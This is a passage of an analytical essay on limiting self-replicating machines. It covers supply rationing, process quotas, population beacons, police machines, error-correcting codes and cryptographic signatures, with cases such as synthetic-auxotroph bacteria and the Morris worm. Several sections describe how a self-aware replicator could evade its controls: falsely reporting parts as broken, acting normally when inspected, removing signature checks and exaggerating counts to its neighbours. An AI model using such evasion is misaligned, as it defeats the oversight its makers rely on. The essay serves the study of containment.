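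Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defined an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to build another like itself. He argued that manufacturers did not need such devices. He called designs with vitamins or broadcast instructions "inherently safe", but only compared with designs that lack these layers. He also conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls. He had people such as terrorists in mind, but a self-aware replicator with different goals could be just as determined and would have permanent access to its own machinery.

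*Self-replicating machines and risk*, a later post on the Foresight Institute's website, questions whether self-replication is the right thing to regulate. It compares two imaginary factories. One makes tiny building blocks from bottled acetylene and assembles them into products, while the other buys finished blocks and only assembles them. The simpler factory could easily copy itself out of blocks, but the acetylene factory would need perhaps 100 times as much machinery to copy itself. The post still considers the acetylene factory more dangerous if the wrong government seized it, and that factory can also build the simpler one. For a supply limit, this means that a machine's closure matters less than how hard its supplies are to get elsewhere, so finished blocks would be much better to ration than acetylene.

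### Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient

Biologists have tested artificial vitamins in bacteria, but nobody has tested them in a self-replicating factory. In 2015, two groups reported strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that need an amino acid not known in nature. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues described theirs in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, and Rovner, Haimovich and colleagues described theirs in *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*. Earlier engineered strains depended on natural nutrients, which they could sometimes pick up from their surroundings or from other cells.

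Both groups started with a strain in which geneticists had replaced every copy of one three-letter DNA "word", which freed the word for a new meaning. They gave the cells machinery that reads this word as the synthetic amino acid, then put the word into genes the cells need to live. Mandell and colleagues used a computer to redesign essential proteins so that they work properly only with the bulky synthetic amino acid. Rovner and colleagues tried the word in 22 essential genes, and their best strain used it in three. Without the synthetic amino acid, the cells cannot make working versions of these proteins, so they stop growing.

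Strains with only one altered gene escaped at measurable rates, because a single mutation could free them. With several altered genes, the rates fell below what the experiments could detect. Mandell and colleagues reported a lowest detection limit of about 2 escapees per trillion cells. Rovner and colleagues found no escapees among about 100 billion cells after seven days on plates or 20 days in liquid. A common American safety standard allows one escapee per 100 million cells.

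A test that finds no escapees only sets an upper limit on the escape rate. If none appear among 100 billion cells, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 billion, at 95 per cent confidence. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion cells, so it could contain up to 30 escapees, and an industrial tank of 10,000 litres could contain up to 300,000. The real number may be far lower, but one escapee is enough to start an unrestricted population.

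Kunjapur, Napolitano and colleagues tested a strain of this kind for longer in *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution and in coculture with mammalian cells* (2021). They grew three populations for 100 days while gradually reducing the nutrient. None escaped, but the bacteria evolved to grow normally at a tenth of the original concentration. If each cell also used a tenth as much, v would fall and the cap would rise even with the limiter intact, because the same stock could support ten times as many cells.

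These are the best measurements of any supply limit, but they concern organisms that can escape the limit only through random mutation. Chemists can make the synthetic amino acid in a laboratory, and a replicator that understood chemistry and had the equipment could make it too.

### Quotas for programs

A program replicates inside a computer controlled by other software, which can withhold what the program needs. A fork bomb is a program that keeps starting copies of itself, each of which does the same, until the computer can do nothing else. Unix-like operating systems guard against it with a process quota, a maximum number of running programs for each user. A program can start a copy only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which blocks the copy if the user already has too many processes. This caps the population directly, and because the kernel counts the copies, the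 programs carry no counter that could mutate.

A host can also charge for computation. Ethereum, a network of computers that runs shared programs called contracts, prices every operation in units called gas. The user sets a gas limit and pays for what the program uses, and the program halts if it reaches the limit. Contracts can create other contracts, and for most of its history the network has charged 32,000 gas for this plus 200 for each byte of stored code. A contract of 1,000 bytes therefore costs at least 232,000 gas to copy, and a budget of a million gas buys at most four copies, which is the S/v cap applied to gas instead of chips.

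These quotas are exact, but only on the host that enforces them. On Linux, the process quota does not apply to programs with certain administrator privileges, so a program that acquires those privileges can exceed it. A program that gets into a second account or another computer receives a new allowance there. On a metered system, a program that earns money can pay for more copies of itself.

### A machine that looks for another source

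A machine with enough of a withheld part for ten copies can't build eleven, however intelligent it is. If its goals require more copies, it has to increase the supply of the part (S), reduce the number each copy needs (v) or build copies without it.

A self-replicating machine could begin to get around these limits by stockpiling chips, either by ordering them before it needs them or by falsely reporting that some arrived broken. This would not increase the total number of chips it receives unless the supplier sends replacements, but the supplier could no longer stop replication at short notice. To prevent this, the supplier can release one set of parts at a time and ask for broken ones back. Trade is harder to police, because a factory that makes solar cells can offer them to anyone willing to sell it chips.

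A machine could reduce v by giving each offspring fewer chips. It could also build bodies with no chips and steer them by radio, using the broadcast architecture to get around the limit. If chips were the only part withheld, and one set could run three bodies, the same stock of chips would support three times as many bodies.

Substitution seems the most serious threat, and Ellery's factory is an example. Most engineers put chips first on their lists of vitamin parts, so he and Eiben replaced them with vacuum tubes that a factory could make from lunar materials. They also chose neural circuits that need fewer tubes than an ordinary computer. They built a two-neuron circuit that steers a small robot around obstacles, but had not yet managed to print a vacuum tube. If human engineers can plan such a substitution, a self-aware factory with the same knowledge might too.

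The kill switches have similar weaknesses. The factory needs nickel and cobalt for its permanent magnets, but an induction motor has no permanent magnets. It can use coils of aluminium wire around a core of electrical steel, which in Ellery and Eiben's scheme is iron with 3 per cent silicon. A factory cut off from the metal depot might therefore redesign its motors, although it would still need new electronics. It could also replace the salt in principle, because lunar soil contains some sodium and traces of chlorine, but extracting them would be slow and take a lot of energy.

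A small cap is harder to escape than a large one. Eleven probes that weigh 70 kilograms each have little chance of building a chip plant, but a million lunar factories might well manage it because they have far more equipment to spare. A supplier who keeps raising the cap is therefore helping the machines build an industry that could eventually replace the supplier.

### Distance from the supplier

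A supplier on Earth can send parts to the Moon within days and exchange signals with it in under three seconds. Signals to Mars take about 3 to 22 minutes each way, so an operator cannot easily correct a machine's movements one at a time. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a constructor there that dropped a part would wait over eight years for new instructions. Engineers would have to store the instructions on board, so they could no longer withhold them.

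A distant machine can carry a limited stock of parts. Enough chips for ten copies would cap it at ten, but after launch nobody can reduce the stock or check that the machine has not found a substitute. The supplier also cannot control access to raw materials in another planetary system. Because the machine has to repair itself for centuries without deliveries, its designers would need to give it more spares or more ability to make its own parts, and either would loosen the limit.

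A store of parts also becomes impossibly heavy if the population is to be large. Ellery's 24 rounds of replication would produce 282 billion probes. They would need about 6.5 billion tons of imported components at Borgue and Hein's figure of 23 kilograms per probe. Even at one gram each, they would need 282,000 tons, which would have to leave with the first machine or be sent later from home. The probes in Tipler's argument could fill the galaxy only if they could make all their own parts.

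## Sensing the population and policing it

Counters and rationed parts hold a population to a size that someone fixed in advance. A machine that could sense how many others exist could instead copy itself while they are scarce, replace any that break, and stop when there are enough, even around a star that no supplier could reach. But it would depend on signals from other machines, which may never arrive, or may be false or years out of date.

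### Beacons and empty stars

In the most direct kind of density limit, every probe broadcasts an identifying signal. Each probe counts the signals from within a certain distance and copies itself only if the density is below a threshold. It therefore has to measure how far away each sender is and recognise repeated signals, so that it counts each sender only once.

A density limit caps the total population only if space is also limited. With a threshold of five probes per cubic parsec, a sphere 100 parsecs in radius could hold about 21 million probes, and one ten times as wide could hold about 21 billion. Once the middle is full, only probes near the edge have room to copy themselves. If the edge moves outward at a steady speed, the population grows with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth.

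The physicist Gerard O'Neill described a simpler scheme in his 1981 book *2081*. When one of his probes reaches a star, it switches on a beacon, checks whether the neighbouring stars have probes, and builds copies only for those that have none. The scheme requires only a yes-or-no answer for each neighbouring star, and the number of stars caps the population.

Two probes could still send copies to the same star. If the star is five light years away and probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the first copy will take 50 years to arrive, and the star will have no beacon until then. Any other neighbour that checks during that time will find it empty. Probes could reduce the problem by announcing each launch, since the announcement would reach their neighbours within years instead of decades. A surplus probe does little harm if it listens for a beacon on arrival and does not copy itself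 when it hears one.

Random message loss weakens a density limit only moderately. If a machine receives a fraction q of the signals and stops when it counts K machines, the true population will be

N = K/q

Losing one signal in five therefore raises the population by 25 per cent. A failure of every transmitter would be much worse, because each machine would detect no others. In Merkle's broadcast architecture, a machine that receives no signal stops, but here it is free to copy itself. Designers could reverse this by requiring each machine to have a recent report from every known neighbour before copying itself. One broken transmitter would then stop all the machines around it from copying, including those that could have built a replacement.

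### The Morris worm

False signals can also stop replication that the designers want. Anyone with a transmitter could make empty stars seem occupied, so designers might be tempted to let probes ignore some of the beacons they detect.

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, made a similar choice in a worm he released onto the early internet in November 1988. The worm spread from computer to computer and checked whether each one already had a copy. Morris feared that other programmers would defend their computers by making them falsely answer yes, so he wrote the worm to ignore the answer about one time in seven. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 noted that he had underestimated how often copies would query the same computer. Copies accumulated on infected computers, many of which slowed down or crashed.

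A check that fails one time in seven slows a population's growth but doesn't cap it. Suppose each copy tries to spread *a* times an hour. While most computers have no copy, the number of copies grows at a rate of about *a* per hour. Once every computer has a copy, one attempt in seven still succeeds, so growth continues at *a*/7 and the population takes seven times as long to double.

Digital signatures would be a better defence against false answers, because a probe could check that a beacon came from a real probe. But they would not help against an escape, since a faulty probe would still have its signing key and could sign false reports of how many copies it has made.

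### Acting on an old count

Even accurate signals take time to arrive. The logistic equation is a standard description of a population whose growth slows as it approaches a limit K. If each machine responds to a count that is T years old, it becomes

dN/dt = kN(t) × (1 − N(t − T)/K)

where N is the population and k is its growth rate when it is far below the limit. To see whether the population settles, let N = K(1 + x), where x is a small deviation from the limit. The equation then reduces to dx/dt = −kx(t − T). A deviation that neither grows nor fades must be a steady wave, x = cos(ωt), and this works only if ω = k and kT = π/2. If kT is below π/2, or about 1.57, small deviations die away. If it is higher, they grow.

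With a signal delay of ten years, a population that doubles every 500 years has a k of ln 2/500, or about 0.0014 per year, and a kT of about 0.014, so it approaches K smoothly. If the population doubles every year, kT is about 6.9. When this population reaches K, the machines are still receiving counts from ten years earlier, when there were only a thousandth as many. They keep copying for another ten years, and the population peaks at about 2^10/e, or 377, times K. Once the high counts arrive, the population in the equation falls to far less than one machine, which means extinction.

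Whether real machines would collapse depends on how they respond to a count above K. The equation was meant for animals, so its negative growth represents deaths. Machines that only stop copying would remain at several hundred times the intended number until they wore out. If they instead shut themselves down whenever the count was too high, they would all respond to the same outdated count and could wipe themselves out.

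With a ten-year delay, the population settles only if its doubling time is more than about 4.4 years, and it avoids overshoot only if its doubling time is more than about 19 years. Distance matters much less on the Moon, where signals between factories take a fraction of a second. A self-aware probe could also correct an old count by predicting what its copies have done since, because they reason as it does, but this correction would fail if one of them had escaped.

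### How plasmids limit their numbers

Bacteria provide a working example of a density limit. Many carry plasmids, small circles of DNA that replicate separately from the cell's chromosome. *A mathematician’s guide to plasmids* explains that each plasmid replicates more than once per cell generation on average when the cell has too few copies, and less than once when it has too many, so that cell division dilutes the excess.

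In the plasmid R1, a protein called RepA starts replication. According to *Coupling between the Basic Replicon and the Kis-Kid Maintenance System*, the plasmid also makes an RNA molecule, CopA, that blocks the production of RepA. Every copy makes CopA, which breaks down quickly, so its concentration follows the current number of plasmids, and no plasmid has to detect the others individually. The delay is short because the whole population lives inside one cell. *Plasmid copy number as a modulator in bacterial pathogenesis and antibiotic resistance* describes another type of plasmid, in which repeated stretches of plasmid DNA tie up the protein that starts replication as copies accumulate.

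A plasmid's measure of its own population can also be wrong. If two different plasmids make the same inhibitor, each responds to both populations, and their combined number stays at the level that one would normally reach alone. Over a few generations, the two plasmids then end up in separate cells by chance.

A mutation that disables the gene for CopA causes runaway replication. *RNase J1 and J2 Are Host-Encoded Factors for Plasmid Replication* reports that bacteria grew poorly when they carried a different plasmid that had lost its copy control. Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, simulated how the damage builds up. Extra plasmids slow the cell's growth, which gives them more time to replicate before it divides, and the added copies slow it further. Eventually the cell dies or cells without plasmids outgrow it.

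Their model treats making the inhibitor and responding to it as separate traits, so a plasmid can cheat by making plenty of inhibitor, which holds back the others, without responding to it itself. A probe could do the same by exaggerating its numbers to its neighbours and copying itself regardless. Control still evolved in the simulations from plasmids that at first neither made the inhibitor nor responded to it. When the researchers mixed controlled plasmids with ones that did not respond to the inhibitor, the controlled ones quickly took over.

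This happened largely because the simulated plasmids could not move between cells, so anything that harmed the host also harmed the cheat. Consistent with this, *A High-Resolution View of Adaptive Event Dynamics in a Plasmid* reports a laboratory experiment in which mutations in a plasmid's replication control never reached 1 per cent of the population and were declining by the end. Mild cheating may be harder to prevent. In simulations, Watve, Dahanukar and Watve (2010), in *Sociobiological Control of Plasmid Copy Number in Bacteria*, found that a mutant with slightly more copies could displace the original, although the original could return once the copy number became very high. Cheats also have time to compete inside a cell. Rossine, Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Intracellular competition shapes plasmid population dynamics*, found that a mixture of two nearly identical plasmids took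 about 22 cell divisions to fall by half as they sorted into separate cells.

Unlike a plasmid, a free-flying probe has no host that dies if the probe makes too many copies of itself. Its designers could imitate the plasmid's signal, but they would have to add a penalty for excess copying.

### The race between police and an escape

Police machines could supply that penalty by finding faulty neighbours and disabling them. Suppose that a faulty machine copies itself once every τ days, and a police machine takes t days to find and disable one. If there are B faulty machines and G police, the faulty ones add B/τ machines a day and the police remove G/t. The police can stop the growth if

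G ≥ (t/τ) × B

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) applies the same ratio, expressed in mass, to a fight between microscopic robots. If lunar factories copy themselves once a year and a police machine needs a week for each faulty one, 100 police machines could hold the number of escaped factories steady at 5,200. With more than that, the police machines would fall further behind every year. The search time t may also rise as the escaped factories spread out or learn to hide.

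Freitas expected defenders to have several advantages. They can build their forces in advance, they don't have to replicate while fighting, and breaking a complex machine usually takes less effort than making one. But these advantages matter only if the defenders can reach the escaped machines. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that predators starting later cannot overtake probes that spread in every direction at the same speed, so defenders that leave the same star ten years after an escape stay ten years behind.

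Police therefore have to be in place before an escaped probe arrives. O'Neill's scheme could provide them, since every occupied star would have a probe that could inspect new arrivals. A mutation would be most dangerous at the outer edge of the population, because an escaped probe there would have empty stars ahead of it, while one in the middle would be surrounded by police.

### Waste heat

Police can look for side effects of copying, since they cannot rely on a faulty machine to report itself and side effects are harder to fake. Freitas studied this for robots, each smaller than a cell, that would convert plants and animals into copies of themselves. He estimated that the smallest workable version would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed them down, a single robot and its descendants could convert the living world in about two hours.

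They would also produce an enormous amount of heat. Freitas assumed 100 million joules for each kilogram built and a total biomass of 5 × 10^15 kilograms, which gives 5 × 10^23 joules. In his simplified model, an Earth 4°C warmer than normal radiates about 10^16 watts more than it absorbs from the Sun. If the robots kept the warming to 4°C, they could release heat no faster than this, so the conversion would take

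(5 × 10^23 joules)/(10^16 watts) = 5 × 10^7 seconds

This is close to the 20 months that Freitas gives. Faster replicators would cause more warming, so they would be easier to detect. He recommended watching for hot spots with infrared satellites.

The estimate may be several times too long. Freitas applies the heat figure to all the biomass, but he also calculates that there is only enough carbon to turn 23 per cent of it into robots. If building them were the only source of heat, the conversion would take four or five months. Peter McCluskey objected that the calculation should use the energy needed to disable living things, since replicators might not convert them. He thought destruction could then spread about ten times faster. He also doubted that detection would be the hardest part, and pointed to AIDS and wildfires as similar problems.

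Slow replicators could avoid heat detection. Freitas proposed finding them by sampling land, sea and air directly. He also noted that plants might regrow faster than very slow replicators could consume them. He estimated that replicators would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all biomass a year to outpace this regrowth.

### False alarms and faulty police

Police who sample the environment for replicators would have to tell them apart from natural cells. In one of Freitas's scenarios, replicators grow on the ocean floor until they warm the water enough for instruments to detect the change. At that point, the lowest millimetre of water would contain about as many natural cells of similar size as replicators.

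When faulty probes are rare, even a good test can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one probe in a million is faulty, and an inspection wrongly condemns one healthy probe in 10,000. The police would then disable about 100 healthy probes for every escape they caught. If two inspectors had to agree and their errors were independent, the police would disable only one healthy probe for every hundred escapes. But police built from the same description are likely to make the same mistakes. A self-aware escape could also behave normally whenever it expected an inspection.

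Police that replicate could become a second runaway population. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled something close to this, although his predators are mutant probes that consume others for material, and nobody designed them as police. At each star, the numbers of prey (R) and predators (P) follow

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = cRP − mP

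Here b is the birth rate of the prey, K is the number of prey the star can support, and a is the rate at which predators destroy prey. c is the rate at which predators turn prey into new predators, and m is the predators' death rate. The predators stop increasing when R = m/c. Forgan's values for a single star, which could support 20,000 prey, leave 1,000 prey and about 430 predators.

Forgan then joined 500 stars into a network with probes travelling between them. In the basic version, both populations rose and fell before settling. When the prey's birth rate varied between stars, the total kept oscillating. Large numbers of prey survived in every version, so he concluded that predators could not explain why we see no alien probes.

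The number of surviving prey, m/c, doesn't depend on how fast the prey replicate, so a faster-replicating escape would support more police without becoming more numerous itself. But police that live only on escapes become scarce when escapes do, so they would suppress escapes without eliminating them. Even if they cleared one star, an escape from another could start again there.

In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) argued that mutant predators could probably still use ordinary raw materials as well as other probes. This adds a term AP to the second equation. If A is greater than m, the predators drive the original probes to extinction and then grow exponentially. Police machines with this ability could eliminate an escaped population and then take its place.

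Chen and colleagues also considered a kill code that stops a probe from gathering materials once it no longer recognises the original probes as its own kind. They advised against it, because linking recognition to gathering makes it more likely that one mutation will damage both and produce a predator that can live only on the originals. But they wanted the probes to spread. Someone who wanted to limit the probes should prefer this predator to one that can also mine asteroids, since its numbers would depend on its prey.

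Police that cannot replicate would be safer still, and Freitas preferred them. For replicators floating in the air, he proposed releasing 88 kilograms of non-replicating robots from each of a million sites. The robots would carry fine nets and could sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. Freitas and Merkle summarise his conclusion that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. People could build this force in separate factories on Earth, but probes around another star would have to build their own police, and one error in the instructions they share could disable both the limiter and the police.

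## Copying the limiter without errors

A limiter written into a machine's description lasts only as long as each machine copies it correctly. This is true of both a rule that probes stop when a region is full and the instruction that gives each offspring a shortened tail. Accurate copying matters most for machines far from home. Ellery and Eiben's two main safeguards for lunar factories were cutting off supplies and correcting copying errors, but Ellery thinks only error correction would work for an interstellar probe.

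### The chance of a perfect copy

Suppose that a copier gets each symbol wrong with probability R, independently of the others. It copies a description of L symbols perfectly with probability (1 − R)^L, which for small R is very close to

F = e^(−RL)

The product RL is the average number of errors per copy. When it equals 1, only 37 per cent of copies are perfect.

Ellery and Eiben put the average error rate for human DNA at about 10^-8 per letter, and the National Research Council's *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* (2005) gives 10^-9 for bacteria. Spacecraft communications typically have an error rate of 10^-6 per bit. Ellery and Eiben write that space engineers can routinely achieve 10^-9 and that 10^-15 would be desirable, because even that rate adds up to 10^-9 per bit over a million machines. The table shows what these rates mean for two description lengths and for a 1,000-bit limiter.

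| Error rate per bit | Perfect copies of 1 million bits | Perfect copies of 1 billion bits | Copies with an error in the limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 37% | almost none | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10^-8 | 99% | 0.005% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10^-9 | 99.9% | 37% | 1 in a million |
| 10^-15 | all but 1 in a billion | all but 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |

A replicator does not need perfect copies to work. The human genome has about three billion letters, so at an error rate of 10^-8 per letter, each copy contains about 30 errors, and people survive them because most do no harm. Safety depends on p, the probability that one copying breaks the limiter. If any change to the limiter's 1,000 bits would break it, p is about 1,000 × R, where R is the error rate per bit. The true value is probably lower, because some changes would have no effect or would stop the machine.

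### From one copying to a whole population

A population of N machines with a single ancestor requires N − 1 copyings. On average, about pN of them break the limiter, and the chance of at least one escape is

1 − e^(−pN)

Suppose the chance p that a copying breaks the limiter is 10^-9. Ellery's 13 rounds on the Moon produce 1.6 million machines, so the chance of at least one break is about 0.16 per cent. His 24 rounds across the galaxy produce 282 billion machines, so about 282 breaks are expected, and the chance of none is about 1 in 10^122. To keep the risk at 0.16 per cent for the larger population, engineers would have to reduce p by a factor of 177,147, to about 5.6 × 10^-15.

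More than 282 machines would lack a working limiter by the end, because a machine with a faulty limiter passes the fault to its offspring. The average machine in the final population is 16 copying steps from the original and would inherit a failure at any of them. About 16 × 282, or 4,500, machines could therefore keep replicating when the others stopped.

### Voting and error-correcting codes

Ellery and Eiben suggest protecting a generation limit by storing several copies of it and taking a majority vote. Suppose errors are independent and each copy has a probability q of being wrong. A vote among three copies fails when at least two are wrong. There are three possible pairs, so for small q the probability is about 3q². A vote among five fails when at least three are wrong, which can happen in ten ways, so the probability is about 10q³. The table gives the expected number of failures among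 282 billion machines under the same assumption.

| q | One version | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 282,000 | 0.85 | 0.000003 |
| 10^-9 | 282 | 0.0000008 | practically none |

The Space Shuttle carried five computers for this reason. Ellery and Eiben also mention *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that survives extreme radiation partly because it has four to ten copies of its genome.

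A machine with three versions of the limiter should take a majority vote on each bit separately. If two versions are damaged, their errors are usually in different places, so the majority is still correct for every bit. For a 1,000-bit limiter with an error rate of 10^-9 per bit, choosing between three whole versions fails about three times in a trillion copies. Voting bit by bit fails about three times in a thousand trillion.

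The machine must also repair the damaged version before passing on all three. Otherwise errors build up along each line of descent. After 24 rounds of copying, each version has a probability of about 24q of being wrong, so the vote is about 576 times as likely to fail as after one round.

Storing everything three times is wasteful, and error-correcting codes protect data with fewer extra bits. A simple one, the Hamming code, adds three check bits (x, y and z) to every four data bits (a, b, c and d). The machine chooses the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

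- a, b, d and x
- a, c, d and y
- b, c, d and z

If the copier flips c, the second and third groups become odd and the first stays even. Only c belongs to exactly those two groups, so the machine can identify it as the bit to flip back. The code uses seven bits, whereas storing three copies would take twelve. It can't correct two errors in the same seven bits, because they produce the same pattern of odd and even groups as a single error in another bit. In general, a code can correct e errors if any two valid messages differ in at least 2e + 1 places.

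Space agencies use a much stronger Reed-Solomon code, which adds 32 check bytes to every 223 bytes of data and can repair any 16 wrong bytes. It works well against damage to neighbouring bits, because a particle that flips eight bits in a row corrupts at most two bytes. If one bit in a million is wrong at random, the code fails in fewer than one block in 10^60. Engineers can also nest one code inside another. Ellery and Eiben cite a result that the resources needed for error correction grow only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially. A p of 5.6 × 10^-15 is therefore not hard to achieve when errors are random and independent.

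However, the factory would have to build its own decoder from vacuum tubes. A neural decoder for a code that spacecraft often combine with Reed-Solomon needs 514 artificial neurons, while Ellery and Eiben's robot controller had only two.

### Checksums and signatures

A machine can also respond to an error by stopping. Freitas and Merkle suggest using a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole description, as an activation key. The new machine calculates the checksum again, and if the result does not match, construction stops. A good 64-bit checksum misses a random error about once in 18 billion billion cases. Each error it catches leaves one offspring unfinished, a loss that a designer who wants to limit replication can easily accept.

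The Foresight guidelines, as Freitas and Merkle reproduce them, recommend encrypting the description so that any copying error turns it into random data. The builder cannot make anything from random data, so an error ends that line even without a separate check. This requires an encryption method in which every bit affects the whole description. With some common methods, a flipped bit in the encrypted text changes only one bit of the result, and with others it scrambles only a short block.

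Neither technique prevents deliberate changes. A machine that edits its stopping rule can calculate a new checksum, and one that has the encryption key can decrypt the description, change it and encrypt it again.

A cryptographic signature can expose such an edit. The makers calculate a fingerprint of the description and sign it with a private key that they keep at home. Each machine carries the matching public key, which lets it check a signature but not create one. If a machine changes even one bit of its description, the signature no longer matches.

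The signature only helps if the machine checking it is honest. A self-aware replicator that controls its own checker can remove the check from its offspring or replace the makers' public key with its own. The signature is more useful to an outside party, such as a supplier who demands a valid one before shipping chips. Even then, it shows only that the description is genuine, and a machine could present the original while building from an edited version. Signing also prevents the machines from making legitimate improvements without their makers' approval, which could take decades to reach machines around another star.

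### Faults that codes miss

The calculations for voting assume that versions fail independently. If 1 per cent of errors damage every version at once, with q at 10^-6, the probability of failure is at least 10^-8. That is more than 3,000 times the figure for three independent versions, and using five versions would not lower this minimum. At that rate, about 2,800 of 282 billion machines would escape. A radiation storm could cause such a fault, and so could a copier that reads one damaged version and writes all the new ones from it. Designers can reduce the risk by using different kinds of memory, storing the versions far apart and copying each one separately.

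A design flaw is in every copy from the start, and accurate copying preserves it. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had two identical guidance computers so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran a routine that failed when the new rocket's speed produced a number too large for it to handle. The computers failed within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. A design error in Ellery's counter would likewise be in all 282 billion machines, however accurately they copied it.

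A copying error can also break the checker, making it accept every description. The machine still works normally and its limiter is still intact, so nobody notices. Its descendants then copy the limiter without protection until a second error breaks the limiter. Before each copy, a machine could test its checker with a deliberately damaged description and continue only if the checker rejected it. This would catch a checker that had failed by accident, but a machine that wanted to escape could skip the test.

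### Errors in the tools

A machine also passes on the accuracy of its tools. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix, a writer on nanotechnology, who pointed out that a badly built robot arm might build arms with the same fault even when following a perfect blueprint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared this with prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) argues that codes can deal with errors in information, but that physical errors need measurement, feedback and quality testing.

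In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) proposed that physical errors explain why no alien probes are here. He took the idea from ribosomes, which are made partly of proteins that ribosomes build, so their mistakes can make the next ribosomes less accurate. In mathematical models from the 1970s, the error rate settles at a stable level if ribosomes are accurate enough. Below that threshold, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses. Living cells normally stay above it.

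Kowald illustrated the collapse with a simple model in which every generation of probes loses 5 per cent of its function. The function left after n generations is S(n) = 0.95^n, and the time in years to build the next probe is

T(n) = 425/(S(n) − 0.1)

The first copy takes 500 years to make, but by the 40th generation a copy takes about 15,000 years. In the 45th generation, function falls below 10 per cent and production stops. If stars are five light years apart and probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and they never get beyond 225 light years.

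In the model, any loss makes collapse inevitable. Kowald acknowledges that a more accurate probe could avoid it, but argues that nobody would want to build one. Tighter quality control takes time and extra machinery, and even perfect probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. He expects a civilisation whose members live for a few thousand years at most to prefer faster, less accurate probes. But every civilisation would have to make that choice, and Sagan and Newman's argument from prudence has the same weakness.

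A tool can also be at least as accurate as the tool that made it. Toolmakers can produce very flat metal plates without starting from a flat one, by working three rough plates against each other in pairs until every pair fits. A laser can provide a standard of length that does not wear down from one generation to the next. If each new machine has a fresh error a plus a fraction b of its parent's error, and b is less than 1, the error settles at a/(1 − b). Calibration against such standards makes b smaller.

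In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes can make replication as faithful as anyone likes. This misses Kowald's point. The errors he describes build up "without a single bit being changed", so better measurement is a stronger reply than error correction.

This decay might not work as a limiter. Kowald's model does not show whether the machine would lose its ability to replicate before its other limiters failed. A worn factory could lose its lock or its receiver while its builder still worked. A self-aware machine could also measure its own arms, notice that they were getting worse and correct them.

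### Designs in which every error is fatal

A designer could accept that errors will happen and make sure that no altered machine can replicate. Freitas and Merkle call this property brittleness and consider it desirable, because a population cannot evolve without inherited variation. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler argues, in a summary reproduced in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, that an evolvable system must regularly tolerate small, uncoordinated structural changes. Most machines do not tolerate such changes; if one gear in a gearbox changes size, for example, it no longer meshes with its neighbours.

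To keep a replicator brittle, Freitas and Merkle suggest describing it with a blueprint that lists its parts, rather than the recipe of building steps that von Neumann preferred. A small change to an early step of a recipe can alter the whole machine and still leave it working. Freitas and Merkle would also give up the replicator's ability to build any possible machine, which von Neumann wanted because it leaves room for evolution. Merkle advised against sex as well, meaning any exchange of descriptions between replicators.

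A machine that fails when its parts change slightly can still have a description that tolerates small changes. Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* points out that in a highly compressed description, one changed bit could replace every quarter-inch pipe with a half-inch one and adjust the valves and supports to match. Compression shortens L and so makes a perfect copy more likely, but it may also make any error that does occur more likely to produce a working machine. Freitas and Merkle note that larger, more redundant descriptions may also make replicators more evolvable, perhaps because a spare version can change without harming the machine. Voting and repair remove those changes, but only while the checker works.

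Ellery and Eiben cite an experiment with Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory and processing time. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated three billion random programs and found 170 that could replicate. Most of these made inexact copies even with mutation switched off, because of how their code worked. The researchers then let each replicator evolve for 1,000 generations in populations of 3,600. About 97 per cent at least doubled their fitness, which here meant replication speed.

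This is weak support for brittle design. LaBar and colleagues mention a replicator that any mutation would kill only as a possibility, and even their least evolvable programs merely failed to improve much. A second test is slightly more encouraging. When the researchers rewarded programs for evolving new logical functions, a replicator written by a person did worse than all 58 random ones of the same length, evolving any function in only one run out of ten. But one program is little evidence about human designs in general.

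Errors in the limiter are the least likely to break the machine, because a machine that loses its stopping rule can still do everything else. In Freitas and Merkle, Peter Silcox raises this problem for machines that replicate by inspecting their own bodies, as in Laing's designs. If accidental damage disables the part that prevents evolution, the machine copies the damage into its offspring. Freitas and Merkle propose spreading the controls through the machine so that offspring without them do not work. For example, the builder might need a value from the counter to position its arm.

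Yudkowsky asks whether anyone has audited a design against likely mutations. A million-bit description has a million possible single-bit changes, and engineers could perhaps test them all in simulation, but the roughly 500 billion possible pairs of changes would be far harder to test.

Brittleness works because random errors almost never make ten matching changes at once, so it gives little protection against a machine that can redesign itself and make all ten deliberately. Ellery thinks a replicator would need most of the abilities on the NASA team's list, such as self-inspection, to replicate uncontrollably. He considers these abilities relatively easy to restrict, for instance by making the replicator's neural networks read-only so that it cannot learn. But he and Eiben admit that no two printed circuits are exactly alike, so the machine needs some way to adjust its networks to the hardware.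 Ellery also expects an interstellar probe to need learning or evolution to cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

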